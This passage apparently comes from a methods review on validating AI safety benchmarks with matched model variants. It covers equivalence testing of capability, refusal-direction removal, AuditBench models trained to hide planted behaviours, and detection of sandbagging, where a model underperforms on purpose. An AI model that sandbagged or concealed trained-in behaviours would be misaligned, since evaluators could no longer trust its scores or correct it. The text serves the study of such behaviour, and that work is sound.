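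A large off-diagonal cell can mean that training changed a second disposition, or that the test for the second disposition also responds to the first. For example, sarcastic training may have made the Qwen model more misaligned, or the judges may have read sarcasm as misalignment. When the same model was sarcastic only because of a system prompt, the judges treated its answers as a performance and did not give them high misalignment scores. The judges evidently did not score all sarcasm as misaligned, which is some evidence that training made the model more misaligned. A second test of misalignment, with another format and scorer, would be stronger evidence.

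In a large matrix, some effects will also look significant by chance. The matrix for 11 characters has 110 off-diagonal cells, so testing each at the 5% level would flag five or six on average even if training had no side effects. A validator who finds an unexpected link should confirm it with another training run before trying to explain it.

Side effects need not make a variant useless if the validator has measured them and has other variants with a different mixture. Suppose that a benchmark's score falls by *a* points for each point of flattery and *g* points for each point of carelessness about facts, with both measured by independent checks. In an invented example, one variant gains 30 points of flattery and 10 of carelessness, and its benchmark score falls by 12. Another gains 5 points of flattery and 30 of carelessness, and its score falls by 19. Then

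30*a* + 10*g* = 12
5*a* + 30*g* = 19

which gives *a* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.6. The benchmark responds three times as strongly to carelessness as to flattery, although the first variant alone would have made it look like a working test of sycophancy. Real scores contain noise and the effects may not simply add up, so a validator would need more variants than there are dispositions to separate.

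## Testing whether two variants are equally capable

Training or editing can also make a variant more or less capable, and that alone could change its score on a safety benchmark. Researchers often check for this by running both variants on a test such as MMLU and reporting that the difference in scores was not statistically significant, but a short enough test would give that result for almost any two models.

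A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero. If the result is not significant, the variants may be equal, or the capability test may have had too few questions to show the gap. People often confuse these two cases. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

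Research on compressed models has the same problem. Compressed models store the original model's numbers less precisely so that they cost less to run. Their makers, like those of matched variants, want to keep capability the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a threshold, set in advance, for how large a difference would still count as equal.

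### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test requires evidence that the variants match, rather than assuming it. Researchers first fix the equivalence margin, *m*. They then test whether the changed variant could be worse than the control by *m* or more and, separately, whether it could be better by *m* or more. If they can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the gap is probably smaller than *m*.

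Write *d* for the observed gap and SE for its standard error. The data reject both possibilities exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin:

−*m* < *d* − 1.645 × SE  and  *d* + 1.645 × SE < *m*

The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate, on its own side.

As Lakens points out, combining this procedure with an ordinary test for a difference gives four possible results. The gaps in this table are invented, and the margin is 2 points.

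| Observed gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | −1.1 to 1.7 | Equivalent, with no sign of a difference |
| 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Equivalent, although a small difference exists |
| 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | Different, and not equivalent |
| 0.3 | −3.4 to 4.0 | −4.1 to 4.7 | Undetermined |

A researcher who looked only at significance would accept both pairs with a gap of 0.3, although one of them could have a true gap of nearly 4 points, and would reject the pair with a gap of 1.0, although it is close enough. The second mistake can happen with real models too. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that keeps some intermediate results at lower precision. Over 25,282 questions it scored 0.79 points below the original, a highly significant drop. But the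 standard error was 0.19, so the 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, well inside a 2-point margin.

Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before measuring, because any pair of variants can pass if the margin is made wide enough afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the term "exclusion bounds" for margins calculated from the data, which show what gaps the data rule out but don't establish equivalence. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) set a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before comparing compressed models with their originals. Kaplan's later study of fine-tuned models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), reports bounds alongside a reference value of 5 percentage points, and acknowledges that this value was not fixed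 before the measurements.

### How many questions a margin needs

Both variants should answer the same questions. What matters then is how often one variant is right where the other is wrong. If two equally accurate variants disagree in this way on a share *p* of *n* questions, Kübler and colleagues show that the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(*p*/*n*)

They take 10% as a typical value of *p* for compressed models. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.10/1,000), or 1.0 point, and the 90% interval extends about 1.6 points on either side of the observed gap. On GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version of GPQA that Wang and colleagues ran, it extends 3.7 points. One run of GPQA Diamond therefore cannot show that two variants are within 2 points of each other, even if they get the same score.

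A test of 1,000 questions can support that margin but usually won't. The interval fits only if the observed gap is below about 0.36 points, and two variants with no true gap would achieve that just 28% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, the formula in Lakens gives

*n* = *p* × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *m*²

The value 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side.

| Share of questions on which the variants disagree | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 4-point margin |
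|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 270 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 540 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,070 |

Singh publishes similar counts for eleven benchmarks, but they are too low to give the stated 80% chance of passing, because the formula accounts for failure on only one side. At 10% disagreement and a 2-point margin, the formula gives about 1,550 questions, but the chance of passing with that many is roughly 60%. All these counts also assume that the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 1 point and the margin is 2, the researcher needs about 6,200 questions.

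The rate of disagreement varies widely between tests. In Singh's data on compressed models, the median was 4.8% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU. Even at 4.8%, the interval on GPQA Diamond would extend 2.6 points. Fine-tuned variants may disagree more often than compressed copies do, so a pilot should measure the rate before researchers choose the number of questions. The pilot should also run one variant twice. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command on the same model, 1.3% of the scores changed because of rounding errors in the hardware. With ordinary random sampling, the figure can be far higher. In Kaplan's compression study, two runs of an unmodified model were both right or both wrong on only 31 of 40 hard mathematics and programming problems.

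Disagreement that comes from random sampling is easy to reduce by having each variant answer every question several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) distinguishes this noise from stable differences between models, which repetition does not reduce. Suppose that two variants disagree on 10% of GPQA Diamond and that all of the disagreement is sampling noise. Ten answers per question would shrink the interval from 3.7 points to 1.2, narrow enough for a 2-point margin. If half of the disagreement is stable, the interval would shrink only to 2.7. Miller warns against reducing sampling noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the noise that remains.

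The simple formula is too optimistic when questions come in groups, as they often do. If several questions are about one passage, a variant that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated that allowing for this tripled the standard error of a model's score on the reading test DROP. The formula is also too optimistic, and unreliable, when only a handful of questions separate the variants. The statistician Robert Newcombe's interval for paired successes and failures is a better choice for short tests. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, uses it.

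### Deriving the margin from the benchmark

A 2-point margin is a convention, and it may be far too loose for one safety benchmark and needlessly strict for another. Published margins vary with their purpose. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, treats versions as equivalent if they are within 10 points of each other, which is the width of its difficulty levels. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences it studies are between 30 and 48 points.

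In a comparison of variants, what matters is how much the capability gap changes the benchmark score. If the score is *a*D + *b*C plus noise, as before, and the safe variant is more capable than the unsafe one by ΔC, then

observed difference = *a*ΔD + *b*ΔC

The first term is the disposition effect the researcher wants to measure, and the second is bias. The slope *b* is the number of points the benchmark score changes for each point of capability. With a crossed design, the researcher can estimate *b* by dividing the capability effect by the difference in capability between the model sizes.

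In the invented crossed example, benchmark A had a disposition effect of 21.5 and a capability effect of 3.5, and benchmark B had 2.5 and 21.5. Suppose that the large and small models differ by 15 points on a capability test, and that the safe variants score 3 points higher on it than the unsafe ones. The bias is then

Benchmark A: (3.5/15) × 3 = 0.7 points
Benchmark B: (21.5/15) × 3 = 4.3 points

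The bias in B is larger than its measured disposition effect, so B might not respond to the disposition. If the unsafe variants were more capable, the bias would have the opposite sign and B's true effect would be 6.8 points. Benchmark A's effect stays between 20.8 and 22.2 points whichever variants are more capable.

The same formula gives the margin, which is the bias the researcher will tolerate divided by the slope. If 1 point is tolerable, the margin is 4.3 capability points for A and 0.7 for B. At 10% disagreement, confirming the match takes about 470 questions for A and 17,600 for B, which is more than the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The benchmarks that respond most to capability need the closest matching, and for some of them no existing test is long enough to confirm the match.

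Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) give a physiological example of the same reasoning in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. A drug halves a muscle's force, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so they set the margin at 0.1. If the measured change is within 0.1, acidity alone does not explain the loss of force. For benchmark B, a capability gap of 1.7 points would explain the entire disposition effect, while for A the gap would have to be 92 points.

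Fixing the margin in advance requires estimating the slope from a pilot or earlier data. Two sizes of one model with the same safety training are a reasonable source. A mixed list of released models is worse because the slope would then include part of the disposition effect. The estimate will be uncertain either way, so it is sensible to use a value from the steep end of its range.

The bias formula assumes that the score changes linearly with capability and that the rate is the same for safe and unsafe variants. The invented benchmark C, which scores completed harmful jobs, breaks the second assumption. The unsafe variant's score falls from 85 in the small model to 40 in the large one, a slope of −3, while the safe variant's score hardly changes. If the large unsafe variant lost 3 points of capability, its score would rise by about 9 points because it would fail at more of the jobs. Averaging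 the two slopes would predict a change of only 4.3 points, so the researcher should use the slope for the variant whose capability changed.

The formula also assumes that the lost capability is the same kind that a larger model gains. For instance, larger models have much more knowledge, but careless fine-tuning may leave knowledge intact and damage the model's ability to follow a format or keep track of a long task. Losing three points that way could affect a benchmark score much more or much less than losing three points of knowledge.

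### Which capabilities to test

The same alteration can damage one skill badly and another hardly at all. When Kaplan reduced the numbers in a Qwen model to 3 bits each, the quality of its answers fell by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems, 0.5 on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step math problems. Someone who tested this model only on word problems would have concluded that it was undamaged. Skipping the model's later layers lowered quality by 0.7 points on prose but 2.5 on the multi-step problems, where the number solved dropped from 19 of 27 to 6.

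The capability tests should therefore use the skills that the safety benchmark's tasks require. For short questions about social bias, these are mostly careful reading and reasoning. For an agent benchmark, they include choosing tools, calling them correctly and carrying a plan through many steps. Knowledge tests are a poor substitute. The ones Wang and colleagues used explained just over a third of the variation in models' ranks on retail tasks. A test described as measuring tool use may not be suitable either. The same researchers tried the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in a pilot and found that it rewarded strict syntax.

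The closest match to an agent benchmark is a harmless version of its own tasks, with the same tools and about the same number of steps. If a benchmark task is to find a person's address and send a threat, the capability task could be to find a shop's address and send an order. Such tasks are slow to write, so there are usually few. With 40 tasks, if the variants disagree on 10% of them, the interval extends about 8 points on either side. Each variant should attempt every task many times, and the margin will probably still have to be wider for long tasks than for exam questions.

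An average over several tasks can hide a loss on one of them. In the experiments by Kübler and colleagues, an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.11 points overall, which was not significant (p = 0.21). A statistical test for the largest drop on any single task did detect a loss (p = 0.014). Requiring equivalence separately on each capability that matters is safer. This needs no correction for multiple testing, since the variants must pass every test, but it needs more questions. Variants with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests would pass all four only 41% of the time.

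Two variants can also have equal accuracy on a test but get different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found compressed models whose accuracy was within 2 points of the original's, although up to 13.6% of their answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Much of this may be harmless noise. But if the losses are all in one subject and the gains in another, the variants differ in a way that overall accuracy doesn't show, so it is worth sorting the changed answers by topic.

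A test that is too easy makes variants look matched. Suppose all questions are equally difficult and the chance of a right answer follows the S-shaped curve from item response theory. A loss of ability that lowers a model's score from 50% to 45% on one test would lower it only from 97% to 96.4% on an easier one. A ceiling like this makes it harder to show an effect in an ordinary experiment, but it makes an equivalence test easier to pass, because a 2-point margin at 97% permits more than six times the loss of ability that it permits at 50%.

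Tests that are too hard can also miss a loss of capability. Wang and colleagues list a GPQA score of 28.0% for Mistral-Nemo, which is so close to guessing that it has almost no room to fall. The starting model's score is the best guide to whether a test is suitably difficult. If guessing plays no part, a test on which the model scores 80% is about two thirds as sensitive to small changes in capability as one on which it scores 50%, and a test on which it scores 90% is about a third as sensitive.

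A model with a middling average score can still get some questions right every time and others wrong every time. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and found 5,604 questions that it always or never answered correctly. They recommend leaving such questions out when comparing near copies of a model, since most disagreements occur on the remaining questions. Leaving them out enlarges any gap in percentage points between the variants' scores, so the researcher has to enlarge the margin in proportion.

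### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

A capability test records what a model did, which may be less than it could have done. Suppose two variants each know the answers to 70% of an exam, but the more cautious one declines 4% of the questions because they mention viruses or malware. If the scorer marks refusals as wrong, the cautious variant gets 67.2%. If the two scores must be within 2 points to count as equal, it fails despite being just as capable. Other dispositions can raise a score. If one variant admits that it doesn't know the answers to 8% of four-option questions and another guesses, the one that guesses gains about 2 points by luck.

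Changes in style can distort measured accuracy. Singh scored one set of model outputs on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with two rules for finding the final answer in the text. Accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. A variant that has learned to be chatty may therefore score lower only because the scoring rule misses its answers.

The first remedy is to count refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers separately. In the study of fine-tuned models, Kaplan also recorded how often a model reached its output limit before answering, and asked again up to three times. The researcher can then calculate the score twice, first counting every missing answer as wrong and then counting every one as right. Wang and colleagues did this with the unusable outputs in a safety benchmark. In the exam example, the cautious variant's score lies between 67.2% and 71.2%. It could be anywhere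 from 2.8 points below the other variant's score to 1.2 points above it, so the researcher cannot tell whether the two are within a 2-point margin. If the variant refused only 1% of questions, the range would be 69.3% to 70.3%, and the refusals would hardly matter.

Comparing the variants only on questions that both answered is a useful supplement, but it can mislead if the cautious variant tends to decline the hard ones. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the researcher can avoid this problem by reading the probability the model gives each option, because even a model that would have written a refusal gives some options a higher probability than others. Miller recommends the same method to reduce noise. Replacing questions on sensitive subjects with equally difficult ones on neutral subjects also helps.

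Capability is hardest to compare when a variant has learned to give wrong answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model gave harmful answers to 54% of new medical questions, and a medical exam would probably have shown a serious loss of knowledge. With reasoning switched on, the same model gave harmful answers to only 7%, so it evidently still had much of the knowledge. The researcher should therefore run the capability tests with the same reasoning setting as the safety benchmark, and repeat them with the other setting as a check.

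A model may also *sandbag*, meaning it underperforms on purpose because it has something to gain from appearing weak. A score well below chance is a clear sign of this, since a model must be able to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently. On 198 four-option questions, guessing would produce a score under 19% only about 2% of the time. Sandbagging would be harder to detect if it were subtler, for instance if the model missed just enough questions to look average.

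A stronger check is to train copies of both variants briefly on correct answers to other questions, then test them again. A few hundred examples can teach a model to use the ability it has, but they can't restore much knowledge about questions they don't cover. If a gap of 6 points shrinks to 1, most of it came from the lower-scoring variant not using its full ability. If the gap remains, that variant has probably lost ability, although the training may have been too weak to change its behaviour. The extra training may also alter the disposition under study, so the safety benchmark still has to use the original variants. A variant that underperforms there too may get a safe score on harmful tasks it could have completed.

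## How closely capability has been matched in practice

Researchers have measured capability after most of the alterations described earlier, usually to check that the changes had not damaged the model. The gaps in capability range from a fraction of a point to 11 points on a single test. Their size depends on the capability test and on how researchers made the variant. Scores on MMLU, the most common test, can stay level while other abilities get worse.

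Two of the studies removed the refusal direction. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked whether chat models recognise that an attacker supplied the opening words of one of their answers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, edited reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

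| Route | Models | Capability tests | Gap | Reported as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction removal (Nguyen and colleagues) | Six chat models, 8 to 32 billion parameters | MMLU, 1,000 questions | −2.1 to +0.7 points | Scores |
| Refusal-direction removal (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Four reasoning models, 7 to 20 billion parameters | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, BBEH Mini | Typically a loss of 5–30% of the original score | Scores with standard errors |
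| Alignment text in pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | Three versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Seven tests | −2 to −4 points on average, −11 to +2 on single tests | Scores |
| Personality prompts (Fitz and colleagues) | Five chat models | MMLU | Under 3 points for one mixture of traits, more for low conscientiousness | Scores and effect sizes |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Three AuditBench models | Four instruction-following tests | A loss of 4.6% of the original score | One average |
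| Fine-tuning to recognise tampered answers (Nguyen and colleagues) | Nine chat models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | MMLU, 500 questions | −4.8 to +1.0 points | Scores |
| Fine-tuning of several kinds (Arcadia Alignment) | Three collections of model organisms | MMLU, instruction-following and three others | Small on MMLU for most models, larger elsewhere | Scores |

None of these researchers tested for equivalence within a set margin, so readers have to calculate how large a capability gap is consistent with the data.

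### Chat models without a refusal direction

Nguyen and colleagues gave each model the same 1,000 MMLU questions before and after the edit. Each model could write at most four tokens, and the first letter from A to D counted as its answer. As a control, they tested a copy with a random direction removed. The table gives each model's original score in percent and the change in points after each edit.

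| Model | Original score | Change without the refusal direction | Change without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Five of the six models moved by 0.7 points or less, and four of those improved slightly. Qwen3-32B lost 2.1 points, from 74.7% to 72.6%. If the edited and original models disagree on 14% of the questions, the median Singh found on MMLU for compressed models, the 90% interval extends 1.9 points on either side of each gap. The true loss in Qwen3-32B could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.0 points, and even the interval for Gemma-3-12B, which had a gap of 0.1 points, would slightly exceed a 2-point margin.

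An edit can change a model's other behaviour even when its MMLU score stays steady. When choosing a direction, Nguyen and colleagues limited how far the edit could shift the model's output probabilities. For Gemma-3-12B, no candidate direction met even a relaxed limit, and they concluded that the edit removed a good deal of harmless behaviour along with refusals. The model's MMLU score still rose by 0.1 points.

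The random edit also changed behaviour that MMLU does not measure. Nguyen and colleagues forced Qwen3-14B to begin its answers with text chosen by an attacker, then asked the model whether it had meant to give those answers. The original model claimed the answer as its own 42.1% of the time. The copy with a random direction removed did so 87.6% of the time, although its MMLU score was only 0.6 points lower. Removing a random direction is therefore not always a neutral control, particularly for benchmarks that ask a model about itself.

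The answer format may have hidden some losses too. Before any edit, Qwen3-14B scored 4.6 points below the smaller Qwen3-8B. Perhaps the four-token limit or the rule for reading the answer caused it to lose marks on questions it could have answered.

### Reasoning models after the same edit

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared original and edited versions of two reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, as well as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used AIME 2025 (a 30-question mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond, and BBEH Mini (a shortened collection of hard reasoning puzzles). The edited model did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons and typically lost 5% to 30% of its original score, so a model that had scored 60% would fall to between 42% and 57%. Single results are noisy, since one AIME question is worth 3.3 points, but ten losses in twelve would be unusual if the edit had no effect.

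Both studies used Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score rose by 0.7 points, but its score must have fallen on at least one of its three reasoning tests, because scores fell in all but two of the 12 reasoning comparisons.

One likely reason is that small errors add up over a long chain of thought. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a single wrong step spoils it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 60.5% of the problems. If its accuracy per step drops to 98%, it solves 36.4%, a loss of 24 points, while a one-step test would show a loss of only 1 point. This example exaggerates the effect because real models can catch some of their mistakes, but errors can hardly accumulate in an answer of four tokens.

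The edits also differed. For these tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues, who suggest that refusal and general ability partly overlap, took the refusal direction from the model's internal activity while it was reasoning. They chose the network layer that best unlocked harmful answers while keeping most of the output coherent and complete. Nguyen and colleagues instead limited the change in output probabilities. Some of the larger loss may therefore come from a rougher edit rather than harder tests. Running both MMLU and the reasoning tests on the same edited models would help to separate these explanations.

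Some edited models also failed to finish their reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, editing with the direction taken from the reasoning raised the share of unfinished attempts on a set of harmful prompts from 2.4% to 4.1%. Using a direction taken from the end of the prompt raised it to 39.9%, and some of these attempts looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave unfinished attempts a compliance score of 0, the same as a refusal, to avoid overstating how well the edit worked. A safety benchmark with the same rule would count about 40% of this variant's attempts as safe because they never finished.

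### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues measured capability after post-training, with the same settings for every model. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Unfiltered web text | AI text filtered out | Alignment text throughout | Alignment text in midtraining | Alignment text in a final billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
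| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 65 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 48 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The three models trained on alignment text lost 2 to 4 points on average, but the losses varied widely between benchmarks. The model trained on alignment text throughout lost 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA and none on IFEval. PIQA offers two answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the model's lead over guessing shrank from 16 points to 5. Adding the text late halved the average loss and preserved most of the ARC-Easy score, but it lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. A researcher who used MMLU alone would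 have picked the model with the largest average loss as the best match.

Tice and colleagues offer some explanations that have little to do with alignment. The developers of the web dataset they used had tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so almost any added text might lower the scores. The added documents also changed the order of the training data. The researchers ran each condition only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the MMLU loss, since both models that received the text late scored 47%. However, those two results are not fully independent, because the models began from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same synthetic documents.

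Tice and colleagues argue that these losses do not explain their main result, and the format of their test supports this. A model that understood the two-option questions less well would choose the misaligned option closer to 50% of the time. After post-training, the rate for the model trained with alignment text throughout was further from 50% than the baseline's, so poorer understanding does not explain why it made fewer misaligned choices. On a benchmark that measures how often models complete harmful tasks, though, the same loss of capability could make the model look safer.

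Their main capability table leaves out the models trained on misalignment text, so it does not give the gap for the closest pair, in which one model was trained on alignment text and the other on an equal amount of misalignment text. Both could have lost similar amounts of capability, in which case they would match each other better than either matches the baseline. Anyone planning to use the released models as a pair would need to measure the gap directly.

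### Prompted personalities

Fitz and colleagues found that prompts can change safety scores a lot with little change in MMLU scores. Their mixture of low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, described earlier, lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points. A prompt for medium agreeableness raised Llama 4 Maverick's TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points and lowered its MMLU score by 0.9.

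Low conscientiousness on its own lowered scores much more. The prompt describes someone lazy, negligent and careless, which is close to an instruction to do bad work. Fitz and colleagues studied this trait further by varying the prompt's tone, word order and ending. The table compares average scores, in percent, under high and low conscientiousness.

| Test | High | Low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
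| MMLU | 86.2 | 82.2 | 4.0 |
| WMDP, biosecurity knowledge | 84.9 | 82.3 | 2.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.9 | 66.5 | 13.5 |
| ETHICS, everyday morality | 69.2 | 54.9 | 14.3 |
| Sycophancy test, accuracy of first answer | 82.9 | 75.6 | 7.3 |
| Sycophancy test, changes its answer when challenged | 29.3 | 76.1 | −46.8 |

These results seem to show a large change in disposition and a modest change in capability. But the accompanying text describes a much larger MMLU effect, apparently calculated from means of 84.6% and 70.0%. A gap of 14.6 points would mean that general knowledge fell as much as everyday morality did, and a benchmark could then separate the variants by capability alone. The first answers in the sycophancy test suggest a gap somewhere in between. They are responses to ordinary knowledge questions, given before the user challenges anything, and their accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

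It is also unclear why prompting for low conscientiousness lowered MMLU scores substantially on its own but hardly at all when combined with two other traits. Perhaps the other adjectives weakened the instruction to be careless. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't assume that a prompt will affect capability the same way when it is part of a longer prompt.

Because a prompt doesn't change what the model knows, Fitz and colleagues suggest that low conscientiousness could produce a kind of sandbagging. This makes little difference to capability matching, because a variant that is careless on MMLU will probably be careless on the safety benchmark too.

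### Instruction-following in AuditBench

After fixing the fault that made some models invent user messages, Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the retrained models for other damage. One becomes peppier as a conversation goes on, one promotes itself, and one is optimistic in certain contexts. All three had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and were then trained with KTO not to confess it.

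The researchers used four tests of instruction-following, including IFEval and JSONSchemaBench, which requires output in an exact data format. On average, the models kept 95.4% of the original Llama model's performance, which would be a loss of 3.7 points if the original had scored 80%. However, an average over three models and four tests can hide a much larger loss for one model or test. These were also three of 56 models, all trained in the same way.

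Sheshadri and colleagues also compared the trained models' answers and internal activity with the original's. The trained models sometimes made up facts they could not know, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, or went off topic. They occasionally produced inappropriate content, including an isolated sexual term in an unrelated answer. The researchers regard this as normal after narrow fine-tuning, but caution that their checks could have missed subtler changes. Random tangents would add noise to most benchmarks, but invented facts are a more serious problem for an honesty benchmark, which might score them as deception.

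### The Arcadia Alignment note and its critics

In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment argued in an informal note that many model organisms have damage that their makers do not measure. In two or three weeks of exploratory work, its researchers tested models trained to play a character, models from AuditBench, and models with emergent misalignment. They used MMLU, IFEval, and XSTest, which measures needless refusals. They also used two less common measures, perplexity on a million tokens of web pages and preference coherence, which scores from 0 to 1 how consistently a model chooses between possible outcomes.

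Most of the models did well on MMLU, but none stayed close to its original on every test. Instruction-following dropped considerably, prediction of web text got worse, and almost every model lost much of its preference coherence. Among the models with emergent misalignment, preference coherence fell at every size, though it fell less where the original model had little of it.

An AuditBench variant of Qwen 3 14B that defers to users produced well-formed reasoning only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. The variant sometimes began its reasoning with stray fragments in Russian or Chinese and sometimes omitted the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. When the researchers forced it to reason, it still seemed to use the reasoning effectively, so it had probably kept much of the underlying ability.

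AuditBench did not base its main results on its Qwen versions, which were trained without reasoning. One of its creators replied to the note that reasoning models are harder to train to keep a secret, but said they would be somewhat surprised to see the same failure in other reasoning models with planted behaviours. Another commenter had found that training a reasoning model on answers with empty reasoning can damage it badly. The drop to 56% therefore probably reflects this training format more than the effect of planting hidden behaviours in general. It also doesn't apply to the Llama models, which do not write such reasoning.

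A third commenter thought preference coherence might reflect a real problem but found the rest of the evidence weak. They considered perplexity a poor measure for chat models, which developers train to answer users rather than predict web pages, so a rise in perplexity need not mean that a model has become less useful. Only models trained to be poetic, flattering or humorous had the larger MMLU losses, and people shouldn't necessarily expect a poetic model to answer exam questions plainly. The commenter also expected such models to follow precise instructions less well, and a model trained hard towards goodness to refuse more often. The only drop in instruction-following that surprised them was in a version of Llama 3 8B trained to be good.

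The third commenter is right that a model can lose points by showing the trait it was meant to have, but this only partly solves the problem of comparing variants. A poetic variant that ignores a request for a one-word answer may be as capable as before, but an automatic scorer can still mark it wrong on both the capability test and the safety benchmark. A drop in preference coherence is also hard to classify. Coherence generally rises with capability within a family of unmodified models, so the drop may be partly a loss of capability, but it may also reflect a change in what the model is disposed to choose. Benchmarks of a model's goals would be affected either way.

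### Fine-tuning with less loss

The training method may matter more for capability than the disposition does. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to claim their own answers and disown those that an attacker had begun. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model generates several answers to a prompt and learns from how they score relative to one another. With DPO or GRPO, every model stayed within 1 point of its original MMLU score. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B by 4.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B by 4.8. (The paper expresses these as percentages of the original score, but it uses the same wording for the edited models, where the table shows that they are points.)

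Changing the disposition did not require the loss of capability. The researchers measured the disposition as the difference between how often a model claimed its own answers and how often it claimed the tampered ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this difference rose from 20.7 points to 63.0 with supervised fine-tuning and to 67.0 with DPO. In Llama-3.2-3B, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of capability and did not increase the difference (2.7 to 1.9 points), while DPO raised it to 64.7.

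The comparison was uneven because supervised fine-tuning used twice the learning rate of DPO, ten times that of GRPO, and several times as many examples as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning might have done less damage with a lower learning rate and fewer examples. Still, Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that DPO kept their clinical models closer to the starting point, so it is a sensible first choice for a disposition that researchers can express as a preference between two answers.

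Fine-tuning had side effects on safety even though the MMLU gap was small. Attacks that forced the opening of an answer became more successful against most of the fine-tuned models, by as much as 28.6 points for Gemma-3-27B after GRPO.

Adapters may also limit the damage to reasoning. The commenter who had trained reasoning models on answers with empty reasoning could not stop Qwen3-32B from losing its reasoning completely when training changed all the weights. With an adapter, the model sometimes reasoned strangely and sometimes normally. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that researchers should test several training runs and, if the benchmark uses reasoning, include reasoning in the training data where possible.

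Arcadia Alignment proposes training a model's motives and letting the behaviour follow, for example by having the model start its answers with a statement that it wants to do something. It also plans to study ways to keep the model's usual assistant character stable during further training. It has no capability results for these plans yet. Its researchers warn that optimising for their five tests alone would not be enough to make a model organism natural.

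### The margin each route has earned

The published gaps give a rough idea of how close a match to expect from each route. For the two sets of MMLU results from Nguyen and colleagues, the table shows the smallest whole-number margin that contains the 90% interval, assuming 14% disagreement between variants.

| Route | Capability tested | Margin the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction removal in chat models | Short-answer knowledge | 3 points for five models, 5 for Qwen3-32B |
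| Refusal-direction removal in reasoning models | Mathematics and hard reasoning | None tight enough to be useful |
| Fine-tuning with DPO or GRPO | Short-answer knowledge | 4 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Short-answer knowledge | 8 points |
| AuditBench's document training with KTO | Instruction-following | None for a single model, since only an average is known |
| Alignment text throughout pretraining | Seven tests | More than 11 points, to cover the worst tests |
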